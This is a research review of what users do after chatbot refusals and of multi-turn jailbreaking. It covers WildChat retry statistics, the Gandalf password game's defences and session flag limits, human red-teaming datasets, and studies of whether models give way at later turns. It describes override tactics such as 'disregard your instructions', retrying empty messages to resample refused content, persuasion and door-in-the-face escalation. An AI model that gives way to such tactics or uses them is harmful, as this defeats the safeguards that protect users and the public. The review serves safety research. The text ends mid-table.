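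People who leave a conversation may not have given up. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025), a study of WildChat, points out that a person may stop because they got what they wanted or because they decided the approach was not working. They may also have opened a new conversation to try again. In one matched pair of conversations from Kireyev's data, GPT-3.5 Turbo received the same copied jailbreak template twice in a month from a single IP address. The user left when the model refused and continued when it complied.

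In the three largest WildChat groups, both conversations came from the same IP address in 77% to 84% of the closely matched pairs. The refused conversation in each pair counts as a departure if the user wrote nothing more in it, even if the same person pasted the request into a new window.

### What the people who stayed wrote

Across the 13 groups, the models refused 22,242 opening messages, and in 3,046 of those conversations (14%) the user sent another message. A model judge sorted these follow-up messages and 2,000 messages that followed an answer by type. The table leaves out empty messages.

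| Type of message | After a refusal | After an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Retries, rephrases or refines the request | 58.3% | 82.8% |
| Jailbreak tactics or escalation | 19.5% | 6.5% |
| New topic | 9.8% | 7.8% |
| Complaint without a retry | 8.1% | 1.0% |
| Thanks or small talk | 2.8% | 1.1% |
| Other | 1.5% | 0.8% |

The first row covers different behaviour in the two columns. Its share is so high after an answer because it then includes ordinary requests to change or extend what the model wrote. The jailbreak category covers stock jailbreak texts and role-play meant to get around the rules, but also manipulation and threats, so some of these messages may come from people who were angry and had no particular plan.

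Kireyev concludes that when people keep using a chatbot after a refusal, they are mostly pressing it to grant the same request. A company that counted every extra message as a sign of satisfaction would overestimate how satisfied its customers are.

GPT-3.5 Turbo's group is the only one in which refusals might have made people substantially more likely to continue. The estimated increase is 8.2 points, but it is uncertain because 76% of the conversations came from IP addresses that appeared more than once. The estimate would be clearly above zero if every conversation came from a different person, but allowing for the repeated addresses widens the interval to include a drop of 5.9 points. When Kireyev compared only conversations from different IP addresses, the estimate fell to +1.9.

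In this group, 41% of the messages after a refusal were empty, compared with at most 5.5% in any other group. Sending an empty message makes the model reply again, and in a spot check the new reply often contained the content the model had just refused to produce. GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals were typically a single stock sentence, and the increase in continued use came entirely from the shorter ones. People seem to have learned that it was worth trying once more after such a refusal. With the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo, continued use dropped more after short refusals than after long ones, so a short refusal does not by itself encourage people to keep trying.

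Among non-empty messages in the GPT-3.5 Turbo group, 17.3% of those sent after a refusal used jailbreak tactics, compared with 4.6% of those sent after an answer. Many of these users were persistent, but the reason can't be determined from an empty message. The sender might be testing the model's limits by exploiting its randomness, or might sincerely want an answer and think the last reply was a glitch.

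### Whether refusals turn sincere users into probers

These percentages describe only the people who stayed in the conversation, so the rise in probing from 6.5% to 19.5% may not mean that refusals led people to probe more. The same rise would occur if refusals drove away users with ordinary follow-up questions while determined jailbreakers stayed.

Among users who continued, the share using jailbreak tactics was three times as high after a refusal as after an answer, but the gap is only twofold when users who left are also counted. Of every 100 refusals, about 86 ended the conversation, 7 led to a retry, 2 to an empty message and 2.3 to jailbreak tactics. Kireyev's estimates, weighted by the number of refusals in each group, imply that 19 of the same 100 users would have continued after an answer. If 6.5% of those 19 had used jailbreak tactics, that would be about 1.2 per 100, which leaves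 roughly one extra jailbreak message for every 100 refusals.

Even that figure could be too high or too low. The 2,000 messages after an answer came from answered conversations in general, and Kireyev did not match them to the refused requests. People who make riskier requests may use more jailbreak tactics even when the model complies. If so, refusals cause less than one extra attempt per 100. But the count also leaves out anyone who left and tried a jailbreak in a new conversation.

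The classification also covers only the message after the refusal, so the 19.5% includes people who were probing from the start, such as someone who opened with a copied jailbreak template and then sent a second one. To estimate how often refusals lead people to start probing, a researcher would need to begin with opening messages that show no sign of it. The researcher would then compare near-identical requests that were refused and answered, and count how many of all these users probe at turn 2, treating those who leave as not probing. If the log has IP addresses, the researcher could also count probing in new conversations opened within the next hour or so.

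Much of the material for this exists, because Kireyev released the refusal labels, moderation scores and numerical representations of the prompts, with keys that link them to the original logs. Someone would still need to judge each opening message and classify the follow-ups in both groups of matched conversations.

Refusals may also be too rare to explain most probing, though estimates of how often they occur disagree. Liu and colleagues put them below 3% of replies, while Kireyev's judge labelled 6% to 22% of each model's replies in LMSYS-Chat-1M as refusals. The two studies sampled conversations and identified refusals differently, so the true figure could lie anywhere in that range.

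### How refusals feel to users

Experiments on refusals mostly measure how people rate a reply, not what they do next. *Let Them Down Easy!* is the most informative about motive, because it assigned one. Each of its 480 participants in the United States saw eight questions, half with a harmless purpose and half with a malicious one, and rated a prepared reply to each. The replies took one of five forms:

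- a flat refusal;
- a refusal with a reason;
- an offer to discuss something related;
- partial compliance, which gives general information without usable detail and never says that it is refusing;
- a full answer.

In *Let Them Down Easy!*, participants liked full answers best, whatever purpose they had been assigned. Among the other replies, partial compliance lowered ratings least, reducing helpfulness, satisfaction and willingness to use the chatbot again by less than half as much as a flat refusal did. The assigned purpose had almost no effect on ratings overall, but people with a malicious purpose reacted more negatively to particular styles of refusal than people with a harmless one.

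These ratings don't show which style leads to less probing. A vague reply might satisfy a curious person, but it might also lead a sincere user to ask for the missing details, which could look like gradual escalation to someone reading the log. The experiment stopped after one exchange, and participants were playing a role, so someone pretending to plan an arson had no real reason to try again. A company could find out by randomly varying the wording of its refusals and recording each user's next message. Unlike an experiment that randomised whether to refuse, this would not require giving anyone a harmful answer.

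Explaining a refusal may help less when refusals are frequent. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 people a series of 18 questions and replies, with few, many or no refusals among them. Adding a reason made people more satisfied with refusals when these were rare, but not when they were frequent. Participants preferred false answers to refusals, although they rated the false answers as less accurate than true ones. The refusals in this study concerned missing or conflicting information, not safety. If safety refusals work the same way, an explanation will do little to satisfy someone who has already been refused several times in a row.

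Interviews give a better idea of why people push back. In *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) surveyed 53 people about refusals in mental-health conversations and interviewed 16 of them, six users and ten mental-health professionals. One user told a chatbot that alcohol affected him more as he aged, and it replied that it could not give medical advice. He felt that it was no longer on his side and began to wonder what would happen to the information he had shared. Several users wanted the chatbot to ask what they meant before refusing.

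One interviewee, who had not set out to test the chatbot, described learning where its limits were. She preferred blunt refusals to gentle changes of subject because she could tell from a blunt one that something she had said was "tripping the system", and she could then word her next message accordingly. A log would show only that her later messages avoided certain words, and the messages of someone carefully testing the limits would look the same.

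Others responded in ways that would not show up in a single log. One user came to accept that the chatbot had been right to stop him. Another moved from ChatGPT to Gemini after a refusal, so her next attempt would appear as turn 1 in a different service's logs. Tang and colleagues interviewed too few users to say how common any of these reactions is, and people with strong feelings about refusals were probably more likely to volunteer.

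Simulated conversations tell us little about what people do after a refusal. *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested chatbots with artificial users in emotionally and ethically difficult conversations. The chatbots' replies could become repetitive or rigidly moralising, and problems grew more likely as the user's emotions intensified. But the researchers had programmed the users to escalate through five stages, from mild confusion to open challenge and then weary defiance. The stage depended on how far the conversation had progressed, regardless of what the chatbot said, so the escalation is no evidence about how real people react to a refusal.

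The way models refuse has also changed since most of the conversations in Kireyev's data took place. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, sent 200 harmful requests to 16 models and classified how they refused. The models gave a moral or legal reason in 70% of refusals and no reason in 23%. OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of their refusals, while those from early 2026 apologised in 4% or fewer. Across all the models, 39% of refusals included some safer help.

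A chatbot that gives a moral reason for refusing tells the user that the request was wrong, and Li and colleagues suggest that people who feel condemned may contest the refusal. Offering safer help could make sincere users less likely to contest it by giving them something to continue with. The researchers did not test either effect on real users. Kireyev's figures for retries come mainly from 2023 and 2024 and may be too high or too low for current models.

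### Two ways to read a retry

Of the non-empty messages after a refusal, 58% were retries without obvious jailbreak tactics. The estimate of how often refusals lead to probing depends mostly on how many of these retries were probing. If none were, about 2 in 100 refusals led to probing in the same conversation. If all of them were, and the empty messages were too, about 11 in 100 did.

A retry is sincere when the person believes the model misunderstood the request and tries to clear up the misunderstanding. The person who made the *Encanto* request might reply that the scene is slapstick and the spell wears off by the end. The same reply could also come from someone who has worked out that the model refuses comedy less often.

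Some retries have nothing to do with safety. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* describes users who asked a model for something it could not do. After it declined, one insisted that it could, and another changed the request to something it could do. The first user was pushing past a refusal, but only because they misunderstood what the software could do. Kireyev also includes refusals about ability, so some of the retries he reports are probably of this kind.

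The text of a follow-up message offers several clues to the person's intent, though no study described here has tested how well these clues work. The most useful is probably which part of the message changes. A person who drops the hypnosis from the *Encanto* story has removed part of what led to the refusal. A person who tells the model to play a writer with no rules is making the same request under a different framing. Sending identical text again suggests that the person hopes the model will happen to answer differently.

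A user's stated purpose is also more believable if it stays the same and fits the details requested. Someone who claims to be a nurse at turn 2, a novelist at turn 3 and a police officer at turn 4 is probably inventing reasons. The reaction to a partial answer is another clue. A parent worried about poisoning may be satisfied with a list of what to lock away, while someone who wanted the dose will keep asking for it. But a nurse might also need the dose, so this clue is weak where experts have legitimate reasons to want exact details.

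All of these clues are more reliable when a user has made several attempts, and most conversations end before a second. They are also better evidence of tactics than of motives. A novelist who has learned that role-play gets results may frame a request the same way as someone with a harmful plan.

Researchers could test how reliable the clues are by collecting retries from people whose purpose is known. The design of *Let Them Down Easy!* nearly allows this, but participants would also have to write their next message after the refusal. Researchers could then check whether human readers or a classifier can tell the harmless purposes from the malicious ones, and how many more messages that takes.

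## People who were asked to probe: games and red-teaming sessions

In a public chat log, a researcher has to guess whether a message is a probe. Games and red-teaming sessions remove most of that doubt, because the organisers tell people to get past a model's limits and record what they try. But everyone is probing from the first message by design, so researchers cannot use these data to study when a sincere user turns to probing. They can still measure how long people keep going once they have begun, and how many suspicious messages they send along the way.

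### Gandalf, a password game

The security company Lakera runs an online game called Gandalf, in which players try to talk a chatbot into revealing a secret password. Each level has a different defence. More than a million people have played since May 2023. In *Gandalf the Red*, Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025) analysed a version that ran for five weeks in late 2024. This version assigned each player at random to one of three OpenAI models and one of three applications: an open-ended chatbot, a text summariser or a bot that was supposed to discuss only wizards. The dataset contains 279,675 prompts from 15,448 players in 36,286 sessions.

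A session in Gandalf is one player's attempts at one level. The prompt templates that Pfister and colleagues published include only the player's latest message, so each attempt apparently starts a new conversation, with no record of earlier attempts.

The table shows the results for the open-ended chatbot running on GPT-4.

| Level | Defence | Players who gave up | Average prompts among players who succeeded |
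|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | 11% | 1.4 |
| B | A one-line instruction to keep the password secret | 20% | 4.7 |
| C1 | The same, plus a filter for certain words | 43% | 16.4 |
| C2 | The same as B, plus a second model that checks each exchange | 39% | 13.9 |
| C3 | Long, detailed instructions | 93% | 33.9 |
| D | The defences of C1, C2 and C3 together | 78% | 86.6 |

Level D includes the same instructions as C3 but looks easier because only players who had beaten all three C levels could try it. A bug may also have made C3 harder, because its instructions contained a second, wrong password for the first three weeks.

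Players were far more persistent than ordinary chatbot users. Their sessions averaged 7.7 prompts, compared with 2.5 turns per conversation in WildChat, and each player sent about 18 prompts in total. The figures in the last column exclude players who gave up, and a few very long sessions could raise them a lot. They also don't show whether a player's tenth prompt is more likely to work than the second. Researchers could check this in the released data, which include each session's prompts and whether the player won.

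Less is known about how players change their approach within a session. Pfister and colleagues mention that players often submit several similar variants of one attack, and 12% of all prompts are exact copies of another prompt in the dataset. The researchers also sorted prompts by technique, but they did this to compare success rates, not to trace the order in which a player tried different techniques. The best technique depended on the application. Telling the model to disregard its instructions succeeded about half the time against the summariser and about a fifth of the time against the open-ended chatbot.

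### Ending a session after repeated flags

A defence can stop every attacker by refusing everyone, so Pfister and colleagues measured its effects on attackers and ordinary users separately. The attacker failure rate is the share of attacking sessions in which no prompt succeeds. The session completion rate is the share of ordinary sessions in which the defence blocks nothing. A developer chooses a weight λ between 0 and 1 for ordinary users, and then looks for the defence with the highest value of

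(1 − λ) × attacker failure rate + λ × session completion rate.

The completion rate counts only blocked messages, so it doesn't measure whether replies get worse without becoming refusals. For example, GPT-4's replies to ordinary prompts were typically about 15% shorter under the long instructions of level C3.

Every Gandalf player is an attacker, so the researchers estimated completion rates for ordinary users with 1,000 general prompts from an existing chatbot dataset and 60 borderline prompts they wrote themselves. The borderline prompts are innocent but resemble attacks. One asks for tips on protecting a password, and another asks how to cook spaghetti, with digits in place of some letters. With GPT-4, the combined defence wrongly blocked 1.9% of the general prompts and 26.3% of the borderline ones.

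The researchers then tested ending a session after a set number of flagged prompts. They selected sessions that the player had won with a final prompt that none of the three C-level defences caught. They ran all the prompts from those sessions through the defences again and counted the flags. With a limit of three, the combined defence stopped 75% of these attacks. Most players who eventually found an undetected prompt had therefore sent at least three detectable ones first.

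This is good evidence that earlier messages can expose a prober whose latest message looks harmless. But 75% is probably too high for a live system. A player facing only the word filter had no reason to avoid triggering the other two defences, which the researchers tested only by replaying the prompts. Being flagged also had no consequences for players. If a third flag had ended the game, some would have been more careful, and others would have started again under a new account.

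The estimate of the cost to ordinary users is less reliable. The researchers had no real multi-prompt sessions of ordinary use, so they assembled artificial ones from unrelated single prompts and made them as long as the attackers' sessions. If every prompt has the same independent chance p of a false flag, the number of flags K in a session of L prompts follows a binomial distribution. The chance that the session stays under a limit of T flags is

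P(K < T) = Σ C(L, k) p^k (1 − p)^(L − k), summed from k = 0 to T − 1,

where C(L, k) is the number of ways to choose k prompts out of L. The table applies this formula to a limit of three flags, using GPT-4's false positive rates for the combined defence.

| Prompts in the session | Sessions wrongly ended, general prompts | Sessions wrongly ended, borderline prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | under 0.001% | 2% |
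| 8 | 0.04% | 35% |
| 30 | 1.9% | 99% |

A fixed limit is much harsher on long sessions, because false flags accumulate.

False flags would probably cluster on certain users rather than be spread evenly, because one person's messages tend to be about the same thing. Suppose the average rate is still 1.9%, but all the false flags fall on the 5% of users whose work often involves passwords, and each of them has 38% of their prompts flagged. In sessions of eight prompts, the limit would then cut off 3.2% of all users, about ninety times the 0.04% in the table. A test that builds sessions from unrelated prompts cannot detect this problem.

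The artificial sessions are also biased in the other direction, because ordinary conversations are usually much shorter than attacking sessions, so most users would have fewer chances to collect three flags. For a developer who gives ordinary users 40% of the weight (λ = 0.4), Pfister and colleagues found that a limit of two flags worked best with the borderline prompts. A company would need its own users' sessions to find the right limit for its product.

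### Paid testers

Anthropic's red-teaming dialogues from 2022 are real conversations in which the model could see the earlier turns. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, paid 324 crowdworkers in the United States to make chatbots say harmful things. Each of the 38,961 dialogues comes with a short description of the worker's plan, written before the first turn.

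The instructions specified four turns, and most dialogues had between one and four. These lengths are weak evidence of how long people would probe on their own. Most of the workers earned a fixed amount for every five conversations, which rewarded short ones, and some reused a single template many times with small changes.

An automatic scorer rated every reply in light of the conversation up to that point, so the dialogues could be used to check whether replies became more harmful from turn to turn. But Ganguli and colleagues based their published analysis on the worst score in each conversation. The worst of four scores will usually be lower than the worst of two, even if the model is equally safe at every turn, so comparing long and short conversations by this measure would make the long ones look more dangerous than they are.

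It is also hard to say which attacks worked. The workers rated about 35% of their own attacks as successful. When three other people reviewed a sample of 1,000 dialogues, the four raters reached a kappa of only 0.49, even on a yes-or-no rating of success. *Holistic Automated Red Teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) does report safety scores by turn, over five rounds, but the attacker was a program trained to imitate these workers.

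Professional testers did better against models with stronger defences. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024), Li, Han and colleagues had experienced red-teamers try 240 harmful requests on four versions of a small Llama 3 model, each with a different safety method. Most of the testers had already examined at least three leading language models before their release. Each tester had up to 30 minutes per request. If the result was only partial or a reviewer rejected it, another tester started from scratch, and up to three people could try each request.

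The testers succeeded on 51.7% to 87.9% of the requests, depending on the safety method. On the three versions where the researchers ran six automated single-turn attacks themselves, the testers beat the combined result of all six by 20 to 65 percentage points. Successful attacks took 12.6 to 17.3 minutes on average. The researchers collected them, along with some from a separate test on biology questions, in a dataset called Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks (MHJ). It contains 2,912 prompts in 537 conversations, an average of 5.4 prompts each.

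Of the successful attacks on the 240 requests, 91.6% took more than one turn. Some of these might also have worked in one, because testers could use as many turns as they liked. The paper suggests limiting testers to a single turn as future work. The gap between people and automated attacks is not due only to the number of turns, because people could also read each reply and adjust, and could change how random the model's replies were. MHJ includes only successful attacks, so it can't be used to calculate how often a model fails at turn 2 or turn 5.

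The testers' comments also suggest that the number of turns depended on how each model behaved after refusing. One model produced gibberish when it detected a forbidden topic and could not recover, so testers had to restart or go back to an earlier point. With another, testers could persuade the model to comply after it refused. Equally persistent testers could therefore produce several short conversations with the first model and a single long one with the second.

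One tester sometimes sent harmless messages, for example about sheep in New Zealand, to separate a new attempt from earlier ones, but didn't know whether this helped. Anyone labelling the conversation message by message would mistake these messages for a return to sincere use.

The results are now mainly of historical interest, because the models had only 8 billion parameters and date from 2024. Newer evidence comes mostly from simulations. *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* (2026) reports that three assistant models gave much more harmful replies when a simulated user spread a harmful goal over several turns than when the user stated it in full in one message. The simulated user followed a written plan, so the result doesn't show how people escalate.

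### Persistence varies enormously between people

A few people made most of the attempts in these datasets. About 50 of the 324 workers hired by Ganguli and colleagues produced around 80% of the attacks. The skew is just as strong on Crucible, a website with security challenges for language models. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) analyses 214,271 attempts by 1,674 Crucible users over 400 days. Users averaged 128 attempts, but the median was 18, and one user made 37,698, more than a sixth of the total. Some users automated their attacks, so the highest counts may not show how persistent those users were.

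Averages over attempts mostly reflect the heaviest probers. The typical player stops much earlier and may have different habits.

On Crucible, people spent a median of 22 minutes on challenges they solved and 42 minutes on those they didn't. The paper suggests that successful users found an effective strategy sooner. Another explanation is that easy challenges are solved both faster and more often. Either way, a very long session is not a sign that the attacker is close to succeeding.

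Attackers do much of their learning outside the conversation in which an attack works. The *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (2024) contains 137,063 chats in which competitors tried to extract a secret, and it labels which chats were practice and which counted towards the score. Ordinary logs have no such label, so an attack practised in earlier chats can appear at turn 1 with no sign of the previous attempts.

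People also learn from each other. *What Victims Take Away* (2026) explains that in Tensor Trust, a game in which players attack one another's defences, everyone can read the full text of the attacks they have received. A player can then use the same text on someone else. The red-teamers Inie and colleagues interviewed exchanged ideas on social media and in group chats, and many said other people's prompts inspired them.

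### Testing without being asked

The Korean dialogues in RICoTA come closer to ordinary use, because nobody told these users to test anything. They chatted with Luda, a social chatbot with the persona of a female college student, and posted screenshots on a fan forum. Luda became popular in South Korea in early 2021. The table shows what the users were testing in the 609 dialogues that Choi and colleagues used.

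| Purpose, according to human annotators | Dialogues |
|---|---|
| No test, casual conversation | 300 |
| Technical tests | 109 |
| Reactions to social issues | 70 |
| Dating simulation or "taming" | 59 |
| Hate speech or harassment | 51 |
| Extracting private information | 20 |

"Taming" means trying to shape the chatbot's replies to suit the user, often in a sexual direction. It has no close equivalent in Gandalf, where a player either gets the password or doesn't. A user who tames a chatbot may want the relationship itself, and each step can look like flirting or play. Taming could well develop over many turns, but RICoTA has only one label per dialogue and does not mark where the testing began.

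Individual messages may reveal little about a user's intent, as in a dialogue about Luda's university. The user asked about Luda's department and height, which would be normal small talk with a new acquaintance. GPT-4 classified the exchange as an attempt to extract private information, but it also had the post's title, whereas a monitor would have only the messages. The title announced that Luda's university and major had been "disclosed".

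The counts can't be used to estimate how common testing is, because people choose what to post, and screenshots of a chatbot saying something it shouldn't are more entertaining than dull conversations. Even so, about half of the dialogues involved no test.

The people Inie and colleagues interviewed also moved between ordinary use and probing. None said they used models only to attack them. They also played games, looked up vocabulary and searched for a recipe for crunchy sweet potato fries. The researchers point out that people learn something about the model from every interaction, which they can later use for either purpose. A sincere conversation may therefore prepare someone for later probing, even if they had no plan to probe at the time.

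Most interviewees outside professional red teams estimated that a single attack took them between 15 minutes and an afternoon. These estimates are a poor guide to how long a typical user would persist, because the researchers first approached the people who were most active in online discussions of jailbreaking. In Kireyev's figures for general chatbot traffic, only 14% of refused users sent another message in the same conversation. Unlike ordinary users, players expect refusals as part of the game, and paid testers earn money by continuing.

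The harm from a success late in a conversation depends on what the person was trying to get. Inie and colleagues give the example of someone who goads a model for twenty turns until it says something toxic, and who is unlikely to be shocked when it does. If the model instead reveals sensitive information after twenty turns, the risk is still serious.

Some probing ends when the person changes their goal. One interviewee wanted a fight scene between Tom Bombadil, from *The Lord of the Rings*, and Drax, but didn't get it. He asked instead for a story in which the two sit in the woods and discuss their inner feelings, and he found it much more entertaining than the fight would have been. Gandalf could not record such a change, because its sessions end only when the player finds the password or stops playing.

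## Do models fail more at later turns, or do users just get more tries?

A jailbreak that succeeds at turn 5 has three possible explanations. The user may have just had five chances, since a model that refuses a request once may answer it the next time. They may have learned from the first four replies how to word a better request. Or the earlier turns may have led the model to answer a request it would have refused at turn 1.

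Only the last explanation, that earlier turns make the model less resistant, involves a change in the model. It implies that the same request is more likely to succeed late in a conversation than at the start. If users merely get more tries, opening five new conversations would work as well as sending five messages in one.

### What retrying alone can do

In *AutoAdv*, Reddy, Zagula and Saban (2025) used one language model to attack others, with the attacker rewriting its request after each failure. Against Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, the attacker succeeded on 35% of requests when limited to one turn and on 86% when allowed up to five. The researchers concluded that long exchanges seem to erode a model's defences.

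Retrying alone could produce almost the same jump. If each try succeeds with the same probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k tries is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.35, the chance that at least one of k = 5 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.65^5 = 88%. This is slightly above the measured result, even though the calculation assumes no weakening by the model or learning by the attacker.

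This calculation assumes that every request is equally easy. Suppose instead that half of the requests succeed 70% of the time and half never do. One try still succeeds on 35% of requests, but five tries succeed on only 50%, because retrying never helps with the other half. The table shows both cases and a milder mix between them.

| Tries allowed | Every request succeeds 35% of the time | Half succeed 50% of the time, half 20% | Half succeed 70% of the time, half never |
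|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.0% | 35.0% | 35.0% |
| 2 | 57.8% | 55.5% | 45.5% |
| 3 | 72.5% | 68.2% | 48.7% |
| 4 | 82.1% | 76.4% | 49.6% |
| 5 | 88.4% | 82.1% | 49.9% |

If the average success rate on the first try is 35%, five independent tries can succeed at most 88% of the time, and less if some requests are harder than others. The measured rate of 86% is close to that maximum, so retrying alone could explain it only if the requests were about equally hard. This is weak evidence that the attempts also improved or the model weakened. But the figures in the middle column are not far below 86%, and without success rates for individual requests, the rise from 35% to 86% isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

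Requests vary a great deal in difficulty. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan et al., 2025) analysed repeated attempts to get several leading models of the time to comply with 159 harmful requests. Each attempt was independent, so earlier ones could not weaken the model. The chance of at least one success on each request still rose with the number of attempts, as the formula predicts.

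Average success across all the requests rose much more slowly. For most of the models it followed a power law:

−log(average success after k attempts) ≈ a × k^(−b),

where a and b are constants for each model. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that this pattern appears when enough requests have a single-attempt success rate very close to zero. Those requests hold the average down long after the easier ones have succeeded. Llama 3 8B was an exception, because the attack eventually succeeded on every request and there was no such group to slow the average.

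Easy requests succeed first, so the remaining requests are harder. This change in the mix of requests, rather than of users, can make a success curve rise quickly and then flatten. A curve with that shape is therefore no evidence that a model becomes more resistant after failing early.

If an attacker only retries, the success rate among requests that have not yet succeeded can stay level or fall from one try to the next, but it can't rise. A rise would mean that the attempts had improved or the model had weakened. In the last column of the table, the rate falls from 35% on the first try to 16% on the second and 6% on the third.

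### More attempts and better attempts

*MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) varied the number of tries directly. It ran five published automated attacks on four models, using the same 159 harmful requests. In one condition, each attack kept its original settings and could use up to 50 exchanges with the model. In the other, each attack had at most ten exchanges and three retries per turn, with no restarts.

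Under the tighter limit, success rates for three of the attacks fell by 12 to 36 percentage points, depending on the model. Rates for the other two never fell by more than 7.5 points. The table shows results for GPT-5, the strongest of the four models. The first two columns count successes as determined by each attack's own judge, and the last column counts only successes on which three different judges agreed.

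| Attack on GPT-5 | Up to 50 exchanges | Up to 10 exchanges | Up to 10 exchanges, all judges agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 81.1% | 45.9% | 11.3% |
| Foot-In-The-Door | 71.1% | 65.4% | 7.6% |
| X-Teaming | 56.6% | 31.8% | 25.2% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 15.1% | 10.7% |
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 24.8% | 18.3% |

For three of the attacks, much of the reported success came from having more exchanges. Many of those exchanges never became part of a long conversation, because an attack could discard a failed exchange and return to an earlier point or start over. Success also rose when Zhang and colleagues repeated entire attacks from scratch. Both results could occur even if models don't become more likely to fail as a conversation gets longer.

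The choice of judge affected success rates at least as much as the number of exchanges did. Chain of Attack had the highest success rate on GPT-5 when scored by its own judge, but under the strict count it was well behind Crescendo and X-Teaming. Success rates of 81% in one study and 11% in another may therefore reflect much the same behaviour by the model.

Zhang and colleagues also found evidence that the quality of attempts matters. When they swapped one part of an attack at a time, changing the part that writes the messages made the most difference. The two attacks that did best under the strict count both write each message based on the conversation so far, instead of planning every message in advance, and the researchers suggest this may be why they did better. In *PsychJail*, Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker to interpret each reply before choosing its next message.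 It succeeded on an average of 87.3% of requests across four models, more than any attack they compared it with.

Better attempts can also fit into a single turn. *M2S* condensed the human jailbreak conversations in the MHJ dataset into single messages, which succeeded up to 17.5 percentage points more often than the original conversations. The text people had written over several turns still mattered, but the back-and-forth with the model was not always necessary.

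*MultiBreak* (2026) offers evidence that models do fail more at later turns. It allowed one attempt per conversation, and attacks still succeeded more often in conversations with more turns, so restarts can't explain the difference. But each conversation length used a different set of harmful requests, and the single messages used for comparison came from a different attack method. The longer conversations may have contained easier or better-written requests.

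### Failure rates turn by turn

The share of conversations with at least one unsafe reply cannot fall as conversations continue, even if the model becomes safer, while the failure rate at each turn can rise or fall. *TAF-MED* (2026) reports both measures for 4,000 three-turn conversations in which a simulated user wanted medical guidance and said they meant to treat themselves.

| Turn | Unsafe replies at this turn | Conversations with an unsafe reply so far |
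|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.4% | 26.4% |
| 2 | 63.0% | not given |
| 3 | 53.1% | 71.6% |

The failure rate more than doubled at turn 2 and then fell, while the running total of failures was highest at the end. Among conversations that opened with a safe reply, 54% had an unsafe one at turn 2. Of those still without an unsafe reply after turn 2, 17% had one at turn 3.

Retrying alone can't explain the jump at turn 2, because the success rate among the remaining conversations rose instead of falling. But a follow-up message differs from the opening request, and if it asks for more specific guidance, a model could fail more often at turn 2 without having weakened. Some models also recovered after a failure. Of the 2,521 conversations with an unsafe reply at turn 2, 495 (20%) had a safe reply at turn 3.

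A test of newer models shows a similar early peak. In *LLM-Based Persuasion Enables Guardrail Override in Frontier LLMs* (2026), one model spent five turns trying to persuade another to write an essay against an established consensus, such as a defence of creationism. The attacker had obtained an essay in 6% of conversations by turn 1, 22% by turn 2 and 26% by turn 3. Turns 4 and 5 together added about 2 percentage points.

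Of the conversations that had not yet produced an essay, about 17% did so at turn 2, 5% at turn 3 and less than 3% over the last two turns combined. The rate rose at turn 2 here too, so retrying alone doesn't explain it. Part of the rise may be an artefact, since the attacking model sometimes refused to make the request at turn 1. The decline after turn 2 is what one would expect if the easier topics produced essays early and the harder ones remained.

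Persistence didn't help on some topics, such as Holocaust denial, where the success rate stayed at or near 0% through all five turns. The paper concludes that refusals on such topics last throughout the conversation, and that ten or more turns would be unlikely to change this. The prediction about longer conversations is a reasonable guess, but the experiment stopped at five turns.

Some studies plot survival curves instead, which show the share of conversations that have had no failure so far. The usual method multiplies together one term for each turn,

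S(t) = Π (1 − d/n),

where n is the number of conversations still free of failure before that turn and d is the number that fail at it. The curve falls even if the risk d/n is the same at every turn, so a steep drop over ten turns doesn't mean that turn 10 is riskier than turn 1. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026) uses such curves for two small models that handle both text and images. Additional safety training moved first failures to later turns, or beyond the ten-turn limit.

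The risk d/n is more useful for comparing turns. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025) models this risk directly over up to eight rounds of pressure on a model that starts with a correct answer. Its failures are wrong answers, so its method could be used to study unsafe replies, but its results don't show how often they occur.

### When every model gets the same messages

An attacker that adapts will send different messages to different models. *JMedEthicBench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead sent the same user messages to 22 models. The benchmark has 2,345 three-turn conversations in Japanese, based on 67 ethical guidelines from the Japan Medical Association. Two model judges scored every reply from 1 (most harmful) to 10 (safest).

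The median score fell from about 9.5 at turn 1 to 6.5 at turn 2 and 5.5 at turn 3. However, the conversations typically open with a harmless question and become openly harmful by the end, so the change in questions could explain most of the decline. Measuring how much the earlier turns contributed would require also sending the final question on its own.

The differences between models are more informative, because every model received the same user messages. Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 stayed above 9.0 at all three turns, and GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini stayed between 8.0 and 9.0. Several models specialised in medicine scored below 4.0 by turn 3. Escalating requests therefore do not inevitably cause a steep decline, at least over three turns.

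Training seems to matter more than size. Two medical models scored lower than the general models they were built from, with 4.50 against 5.60 for the smaller pair and 4.85 against 6.40 for the larger. These scores are averages over the conversation, so they show that the medical versions were less safe overall but not whether they declined faster.

The two judges agreed closely on how the models ranked (a correlation of 0.975) but much less on individual replies (0.643). The comparison between models is therefore more reliable than the score for any single turn.

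### The same request after different histories

A cleaner test keeps the final message identical and changes only what comes before it. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, did this with nine commercial models in August 2026. Each of 60 questions asked for a negative opinion, namely which institution of a certain type best fitted some allegation. Jordan sent each question ten times in each of several conditions:

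- as the opening message;
- after a harmless factual question about the same type of institution;
- after a much more extreme version of the same request, which the model was meant to refuse.

The table shows how often each model gave the opinion.

| Model | As the opening message | After a harmless question | After the extreme request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3% | 10.8% | 65.8% |
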